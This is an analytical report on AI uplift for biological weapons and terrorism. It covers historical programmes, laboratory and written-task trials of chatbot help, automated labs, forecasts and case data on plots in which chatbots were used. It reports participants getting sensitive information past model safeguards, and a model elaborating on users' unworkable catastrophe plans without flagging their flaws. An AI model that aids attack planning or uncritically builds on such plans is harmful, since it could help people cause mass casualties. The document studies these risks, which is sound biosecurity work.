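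The American programme ran from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley titled her chapter on it "Scientific Progress, Operational Failure". Good research evidently did not lead easily to a usable weapon. She groups small programmes under "the Constraints of Covertness". A government hiding its work can't recruit openly, ask foreign experts for advice or test its products in view of others. Iraq worked under these limits in the 1980s but had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the 1991 Gulf War. It never used them, and many outside experts considered them crude. Lack of skill seems to have limited the quality of Iraq's weapons more than its ability to produce them.

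These programmes are strong evidence that a document is a poor substitute for the person who wrote it, but they set a high standard for success. Armies wanted weapons that they could mass-produce, store and rely on in war, whereas a terrorist might be satisfied with much less. The Soviet Union also succeeded eventually, so its difficulties delayed its programme but didn't stop it, and AI might shorten such a delay.

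### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, had acted alone. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him. A National Academies panel reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material had come from.

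If investigators were right, Ivins did alone, with a fraction of Aum's resources, what the cult could not. He had more skill, but he also had authorised access to the organism and to a well-equipped laboratory, and Aum had neither. The comparison therefore cannot show that skill was the bottleneck, although people often cite it as proof. Whichever made the difference, restricting AI outputs would not have affected Ivins, because he did not need information from a chatbot.

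### What text, video and advice can teach

"Tacit knowledge" covers several kinds of know-how, some easier to pass on than others. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an article for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, describes three that earlier researchers had distinguished: bodily skill, such as a steady hand; expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't; and team knowledge, which members of a group share and build up by working together.

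Of the parts of hands-on skill, a chatbot is best placed to supply judgement, because a user can ask it about an unexpected result. This works only if the user notices what went wrong and the chatbot answers correctly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice.

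Physical skill is harder to teach in words. Video helps, as it did for Anders Breivik, but the learner still has to practise. A chatbot that can analyse photographs might help correct some mistakes sooner. Team knowledge is the hardest to write down, because no single member has all of it. A chatbot can answer questions from several specialities in place of absent colleagues, but it lacks information about a particular laboratory's quirks unless somebody describes them.

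In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue that safety assessors should stop treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. They break it down into separate abilities and argue that AI models can put into words what each one requires. By their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words, so a model that explains things well would reduce the amount of tacit knowledge a project needs, even though it can't pass on a hands-on feel for the work.

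Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Breivik, who had no scientific training. They consider his bomb-making more complex than the laboratory work involved in handling animal viruses. Danzig would presumably object that bomb-making is chemistry, the field in which Aum also did best, and that biology is hard for reasons other than complexity. A beginner may find a long procedure that works the same way every time easier than a short, unpredictable one.

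They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate enough to help a motivated user develop a weapon. Nobody tested the guidance in a laboratory, so the exercise doesn't show whether a reader could carry it out. In a later RAND study of computer-based skills, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised biological software and found that the agents could take the first steps in using it. That could reduce the expertise needed for design work, but it provides little evidence about laboratory work.

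Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that new tools remove the skill barrier. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), she argued that each new technology, including AI, requires new expertise to solve the problems it creates, and that a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into the ability to make weapons.

### SecureBio's reply

Jia and her six co-authors, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, disagree most with that last point. They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire and is a real barrier for novices. But they think the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so they regard inexperience as weak protection. An assessor should ask which skills a dangerous outcome requires and how long those take to learn. Grouping basic skills, such as handling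 a pipette, with advanced ones, such as diagnosing a never-before-seen failure, makes them all look as hard to learn as the most advanced.

They arrange the skills on a scale from routine work to expert judgement:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
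| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the skills near the top of the table are easy to acquire because training material is plentiful, people can become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms that is open to school pupils. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

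This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn basic laboratory work. But most of them learned it from teachers in equipped laboratories, with colleagues to ask and no need to work in secret. Aum's biologists had more formal training than most iGEM competitors and still failed, although poor management may have contributed as much as lack of skill.

A beginner's success also depends on noticing mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right at the first attempt is about 11%. If the beginner can try each step up to three times, the chance rises to about 92%, but only if they can tell when a step has failed. Persistence can therefore make up for a lot of clumsiness, as Jia and colleagues suggest, but for much less if failures are hard to see. Recognising failures is the sort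 of judgement that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found missing and that a chatbot might provide.

The article's most important claim, that the simplest route needs only foundational skills, is also the hardest to check. Supporting it would require describing the route, which a responsible author won't do in print. Readers have to weigh the word of seven experienced scientists against that of historians who interviewed people who had made weapons. The two groups may also have different weapons in mind, since the historians mostly studied what armies wanted.

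If Jia and colleagues are right, something other than laboratory skill has prevented attacks. At the 2022 rate, American universities produce well over a million biology graduates in a decade, and hardly any have tried to cause an epidemic. Perhaps almost nobody with the training wants to, or those who do may lack materials or not know what to make, as Esvelt argued. If skill is easy to acquire, withholding information becomes more valuable, but only if people are held back by a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of intent.

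### Laboratories run by AI

Automation might let someone skip the training. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, carries out experiments that a user requests in plain language. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an early version, and *Nature* published the full study in November 2026. Between them, several AI agents search the literature, plan the experiment, check which supplies are in stock and write the code that controls the instruments. Robotic arms move the samples, and the agents use the results to revise the plan.

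In the most demanding test, AutoDNA stored a digital message in DNA and read it back without error. The test lasted about eight and a half days and took 11,382 hardware operations, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026). In another test, AutoDNA improved a method of making DNA until the yield was comparable to that of human experts.

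The system's robots handle the manual skill, and its software also supplied some know-how that its users had not. In one test of the early version, an agent inferred that the sample tubes should be closed and added the step, which nobody had mentioned. It also corrected its code, which had left out the transfer of a sample. Experienced staff do such things without being told, so these small examples suggest that software can supply some of the judgement that written instructions omit.

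AutoDNA still relied on experts, even though the person requesting an experiment did not have to be one. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replaced its supplies, intervened after a few equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells or animals. The researchers also did not measure how much the system helps a novice, let alone a novice attempting something dangerous. AutoDNA has not yet been tested on what Danzig and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley consider the hardest part, which is keeping organisms alive and predictable.

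Copying the laboratory would also be difficult. Instruments from different manufacturers use different software, and without a common standard each automated laboratory could become a custom engineering project. The Stanford scientist James Zou made this point in a commentary on the study, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) on the Chinese news site 新浪网 (Sina). This illustrates Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about new tools, because a group that built such a system in secret would need fewer people who can work at a bench and more who can make 20 kinds of machine work together.

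Renting time in someone else's laboratory is the easier option. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to a remotely operated laboratory and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Customers of such a service do not need bench skill, but the operator can see what they order. Zou advises screening proposed experiments before machines run them, because "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". AutoDNA's simulation can catch an instruction to measure a sample that isn't there yet, but it does not judge whether anyone should do the experiment. Haibo Chen, one of the system's creators, told *Nature* that the laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, with human authorisation and a way to pause work in progress.

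Reliability also remains a problem. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, mixed-up samples and unnoticed failures as difficulties in automated biology. In 2023, the operators of an automated materials laboratory in California reported making dozens of new substances, but their paper needed a correction after outside scientists questioned the results, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The operators were experts who published their work openly, but it still took other experts to find the problem.

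For now, automation makes access to the equipment, rather than skill, the main obstacle. That helps an attacker only if the equipment's operators fail to check orders, or if the equipment becomes cheap and simple enough to run privately.

### How much the historical cases can prove

Bleek counted only two known attempts by non-state actors to produce and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's, which failed, and the 2001 letters, which killed five people. Even if half of all groups like Aum would succeed, a single failure would be unsurprising, so the case can support very different conclusions. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography from the US National Defense University, notes that writers on both sides of the debate cite the cult. Sceptics emphasise how little a rich and educated group achieved, while others emphasise that it tried at all, kept going after repeated failures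 and eventually killed people by another method.

Forecasts based on these cases have a poor record. After the Tokyo attack, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). Adalja (2015) recalled in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that a US commission had predicted in 2008 that one would happen by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No such attack came. The forecasters had probably given too much weight to the spread of biological knowledge and too little to everything else an attacker needs. But the absence of attacks does not show whether the main obstacle was a lack of skill, materials or willing people.

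The state programmes involved thousands of people over decades, so they offer more detail, and they are the best evidence that documents alone transfer skill poorly. They are weaker evidence about advice from an AI system. The scientists in Kazakhstan had written procedures and some staff from the older site, and Aum had textbooks and a virologist, but neither group could describe a failed batch to such a system and ask what to try next. Their difficulties therefore do not show how much that advice would have helped.

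## Controlled trials of AI help with biology

Since 2024, researchers have been measuring how much AI advice helps people with biology. Participants in the earliest trials wrote plans, and those in later ones answered hard questions or spent weeks working in a laboratory. AI has helped people much more with tasks done at a computer than with laboratory work, and researchers disagree about why.

### Attack plans on paper

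In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), RAND researchers asked small teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only teams' plans, those made with one model were slightly more workable and those made with the other slightly less, but chance could explain both differences. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 that year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

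These studies are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's.

Anthropic found a clearer advantage when it tested its Claude 4 models in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Everyone could use the internet, and some could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The groups were so small that the size of the Claude users' advantage is uncertain. Grading against a list also favours complete plans, and language models are very good at producing documents that look complete.

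### Novices answering hard questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with right answers instead. (*In silico* means done on a computer, and dual-use knowledge can be used for good or harm.) Scale AI, a data company, ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley.

The 57 participants were all novices in biology. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy. Over two months, they answered multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. There were eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Participants working with AI could choose among leading models of mid-2025, including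 OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could check one model's answer against another's.

Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. Their accuracy rose to roughly three and a half times its level without AI, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large gain, although they still got most of the questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues say AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

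The questions were hard for specialists too. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four question sets where the two groups could be compared. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and the novices with AI scored 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, so their scores probably understate what they could do with more time and help.

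AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where people without it scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Everyone in that task received the most important scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task depend more on reading than on searching. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other tasks may have come from finding information that was already public. That saves time but is less worrying than supplying information a determined reader could not find. The evidence for this explanation is thin because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

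The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, about twice the assisted novices' score. On a set of questions about laboratory research, the best model scored 61% and the assisted novices 42%. The novices evidently asked the wrong questions or rejected some right answers. They beat the best model by 28% to 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, but some participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

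Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When those with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than in an exam because they can waste weeks of work.

According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The main text supports a weaker claim. The researchers analysed participants' written comments, partly with a language model, and found no sign of difficulty in 89.6% of cases. Someone who met a refusal and did not mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The participants were also answering exam questions rather than asking for help with an attack, and only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its stricter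 protections. The study shows that safeguards did not hinder most participants in this exercise, but it is little evidence of how those protections handle an openly dangerous request.

### Trials with trained biologists

AI companies publish some of their trials in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons work had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virology that other scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, each of which would make the procedure fail.

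Biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average and did significantly better than those with only the internet. The averages were 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. The newer model is unlikely to be less helpful. The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, and the Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one helps more than another.

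Nobody produced a complete procedure, and all but two of the Mythos Preview users made at least four critical errors. Four fatal errors are as bad as seven if people follow the instructions exactly as written, so an improvement from seven to four helps only someone who can recognise and correct the rest. The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors over five attempts, so the biologists added little to its work. Anthropic notes that even a perfect document would leave a lot of difficult lab work to do.

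Another ten biologists used the model to plan an imaginary biological catastrophe. Graders found technical gaps in even the best plans, and saw the model elaborate on people's unworkable ideas without pointing out that they would not work. Specialists in virology and weapons defence did better, and consistently built largely feasible scenarios. Most of them thought the model had saved them meaningful time, but none thought it compared with a world-leading expert. Several felt it was most helpful in the fields they knew least about, though one of them pointed out that people may miss errors in unfamiliar fields.

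In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes an exercise about protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists each worked with a partner skilled at using language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialised knowledge. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

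Anthropic considered this its strongest sign that the model might be able to substitute for scarce experts. But every team had the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. With six teams, two unusually able pairs could also have produced the result. In a separate trial, five teams of three planned an attack with Mythos 5, and every plan had critical gaps. The teams said the model helped least with acquiring and producing the agent, the stages where the historical programmes also struggled.

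By the time it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was treating its best models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not as able to replace rare experts. The trials in its system cards support the judgement about experts better than the one about people with basic training, because the participants had doctorates and were tested only on written work.

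### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Very few trials have had people do laboratory work. In the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The results slightly favoured AI, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Between June and August 2025, they attended 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. A random half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous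 requests.

The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of building a virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

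*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
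| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks, compared with four in the AI group. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. In the full sample, people with AI succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

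Hong and colleagues then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. Their statistical model put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This could matter outside the trial, because an attacker could continue beyond eight weeks, and someone who has got further may be closer to finishing. But people without AI would also have kept learning, and the trial cannot show whether they would have caught up.

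The table offers support for both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, which many people had expected them to need. That fits the claim by Jia and colleagues that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills quickly. The low success rates on the later tasks fit the opposite view, at least for people with only eight weeks.

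The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one continuous piece of work. But they could use AI only during sessions, and they were paid volunteers with no strong reason to persist.

### What nine completions can show

With four completions in the AI group and five in the internet group, the trial can't establish whether AI made a difference. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the chance of finishing by about three quarters, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

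The range is so wide because few people completed the core tasks. Suppose that AI really doubles a novice's chance of completing them, from 4% to 8%. In a trial of this size, about three people in the internet group and six in the AI group would finish on average, but the AI group would still come out behind in about one in ten such trials. In the actual trial, five people finished in the internet group and four in the AI group, so one more completion in the AI group would have produced a tie.

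Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. This is the best single estimate available, and it points to a modest benefit. But the researchers devised the analysis after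 the trial, when they knew that there were few completions, so it deserves less weight than one chosen in advance. The estimate applies to mid-2025 models and to people who had received four hours of training in how to use them.

Only people who had succeeded at growing cells could try to produce the virus, so about 12% of the internet group completed both tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at the other two, about 2% of the group would have completed all three, but 6.6% did. The same people therefore tended to succeed at all three, as Sandberg and Nelson assumed in their model of biological attacks. This suggests that the novices most likely to cause harm are a capable minority, and that we can learn little about them from an average.

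### Wrong advice or missing skill?

Rodriguez and colleagues, working at SecureBio and RAND, tested many people's interpretation that the trial proved hands-on skill was the obstacle. They looked at the DNA task, the only one in which the AI group did worse. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. These choices require no manual skill, so a good AI model should have been able to help.

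Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 (21%) of those 56 succeeded, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. However, many people had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had used in their final attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination and four more had used an unsuitable method. Only 29 people could therefore have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41%.

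If better advice had led all 60 people to start the bench work correctly, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This calculation is optimistic, because people who chose correctly were probably also better than average at bench work. It still suggests that the trial underestimates how much a model with more reliable advice could help beginners.

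The two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, so the wrong advice in the transcripts, which Hong and colleagues also noticed, does not mean that AI made people worse at choosing materials. However, the notebooks show that requests did not reliably match what people used.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If novices no longer have to write good questions, one of the main obstacles in the trial becomes smaller. However, correct advice in a transcript does not ensure a correct result at the bench, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

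### Why test scores overstated the effect

People who had OpenAI's o3 and several similar models for eight weeks were no more likely to finish than people without them. Test scores before the trial had suggested a much larger benefit. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests measure something different from what a novice needs. Experts write the questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A beginner may not know which facts are relevant, and often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the follow-up question that would expose it. Similarly, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, which involved no laboratory work, failed to make use of much of the models' ability.

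Some of what beginners had to learn is also easier to show than to describe. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Four in ten AI users never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined a photograph of a failed experiment. But participants who uploaded more images, or used AI more, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use might not have changed the result.

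Ordinary tests have also become less informative as models have improved. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge no longer distinguish between leading models, which score close to the maximum and well above experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest model performed strongly, with a mix of gains and losses compared with earlier models and no sudden jump in ability. Flat scores on such tests could mean either that models have stopped improving or that the tests have become too easy.

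Several groups are therefore building tests closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, on the grounds that the tidy charts in published papers leave out the failures and ambiguous images that scientists deal with every day. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. The agents interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

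That weakness matters for novices, who mostly need to know what to try next. It may be easy to fix, since a one-sentence hint showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge. The scores may also slightly understate the agents' performance, because the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, and a sensible alternative could lose marks.

Simulations are another option. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to carry out a fully simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. Such a test can show whether a model plans a whole sequence of work correctly, but not what happens when a beginner contaminates a sample and doesn't notice.

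### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions of biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Median prediction of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
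|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents, including the experts, overestimated how many novices could do the work even without AI, and also how much AI would help. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, though the groups were small, so the ranking is only suggestive. The result casts some doubt on risk estimates that depend on expert judgement, including the ones behind many restrictions.

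Learning the result changed respondents' views of the danger only slightly. They had estimated the chance that human action would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A small change was reasonable because nine completions are weak evidence, and because the estimate also covers laboratory accidents, which depend less on what novices can do.

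Survey respondents also estimated the risk under a more worrying result. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median respondent would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%, a little over twice the original estimate. This increase is smaller than the fivefold increase in laboratory success, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

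The median respondent predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. Respondents made this prediction before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the transcripts. They may have overcorrected after seeing AI do worse than they expected. Forecasters have generally underestimated how quickly models improve on biology tests.

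### Experts and newer models

Even a much larger trial of novices might miss the people who matter most, trained biologists. They can recognise bad advice, ask precise questions and do the bench work, so the same model might bring them closer to success than it would a beginner. OpenAI's 2024 study found larger gains for biologists than for students, although chance could explain them.

Experts have less to learn than novices, and there are far fewer of them. The specialists who tested Claude mostly reported that it saved time rather than giving them new ideas. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, novices are the right people to study. The right group probably differs between a known agent, which someone could make by following published work, and a new one, which would require research.

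No published laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps experts. In METR's article, a researcher who worked on the novice trial explains why such a study would be harder to run. Expert teams are more difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and realistic tasks need closer supervision because the results could themselves be dangerous.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models either, with novices or experts. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new leading models during the trial. METR's article proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. A repeat with current models would also help settle the argument about the transcripts. If wrong advice was the main obstacle in 2025, many more novices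 should now succeed at assembling DNA. Better advice should make much less difference if the main obstacle was lab skill.

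## What attackers and investigators have obtained from chatbots

The volunteers in laboratory trials did not want to hurt anyone. Evidence about people who did, and who used chatbots to prepare, comes from police investigations, interviews with former fighters and criminals' own discussions. Testers also pose as attackers to see what a chatbot will give them. These tests can show that dangerous help is available, but only real cases show whether attackers ask for it and what else they need.

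### Plots in Europe and North America

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has collected cases from Europe and North America. Its report *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. ICCT had identified at least eleven since the beginning of 2025. The report focuses on help with attacks rather than propaganda, which many extremists already make with AI. It also mentions a teenager whom Canadian police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning, but have released few details.

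Twelve plots is a small share of the total. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 58 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024 alone. More than twelve plots probably involved AI, because investigators don't always search a suspect's chats or publish what they find.

Individual cases give a better idea of what the chatbots contributed. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) describes three from the first half of 2025, but considers it unclear whether at least two were terrorism. According to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT before a deadly explosion in New Delhi. The FBI found that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in California had done similar research.

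| Attack | Reported use of AI | What else the attacker had |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025: vehicle explosion | Planning, including questions about explosives | Army special forces training |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025: clinic bombing | Research on explosives | Chemicals that another man allegedly supplied |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025: school stabbing | Drafting a manifesto and preparing the attack | A knife |
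| New York, June 2025: device thrown onto subway tracks | Help making the device, by the suspect's own account | Chemicals he had allegedly bought online |
| New Delhi, November 2025: explosion near the Red Fort | Research on bomb-making | Associates who allegedly held a large store of explosives |

Every attacker in the table had something a chatbot could not supply. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the Las Vegas attacker only publicly available information, along with warnings against doing harm. The 16-year-old Finnish attacker used a knife, which required no technical instructions. Wells concluded that none of the public cases up to September 2025 showed AI providing a capability that would otherwise have been hard to get.

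The bombings in Palm Springs and New Delhi are harder to dismiss because, in both cases, people researched explosives with a chatbot before a bomb went off. But the materials came from elsewhere, and the chat records don't show what those people would have done if the chatbot had refused.

Chat records are still better evidence than most earlier researchers had. A chat log has dates, like the hard-drive files that Gill and colleagues wanted. It also shows what the user already knew and whether they came back for advice after something failed. Full logs from even a dozen plots could show where each plotter got stuck. So far, the public has mostly seen excerpts that police or prosecutors chose to release, often to show intent.

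### Why the number of cases will rise anyway

More than a billion people now use AI, and a few of them are planning violence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people plot an attack each year and that they use chatbots about as often as everyone else. If the share of the population using chatbots rises from 10% to 40% over a few years, the number of plots involving AI rises from 10 to 40. Because of this base-rate problem, a newspaper could truthfully report that such plots had quadrupled, even though plots overall were no more common or dangerous than before. Benson criticized researchers on similar grounds for blaming the internet for terrorism because every terrorist had used it.

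Wells, a security consultant and former head of research at the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, predicted such a rise. Many people now ask a chatbot what they once typed into a search engine, and much of the growth comes from young people, an important group for extremist recruiters. He therefore expected AI to appear in more investigations and prosecutions, and warned that analysts would have to work out whether terrorists had gained new capabilities or were just using chatbots the way everyone else does.

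Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives the largest public count, referring to more than 30 cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI served as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. This is good evidence that attackers use many different chatbots, but the same caution applies, because the count does not show that AI caused the deaths. If every attacker used a chatbot for something, a count like this would link AI to every victim, even where the chatbot made no difference.

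Researchers could make better comparisons by checking whether serious plots become more common as AI use spreads, whether plotters who use AI get further than similar plotters who don't, or whether plotters use chatbots more than other people of the same age. Twelve plots are too few for any of these comparisons, and the second would also run into the chicken-and-egg problem that Gill and colleagues described.

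### Boko Haram's AI units

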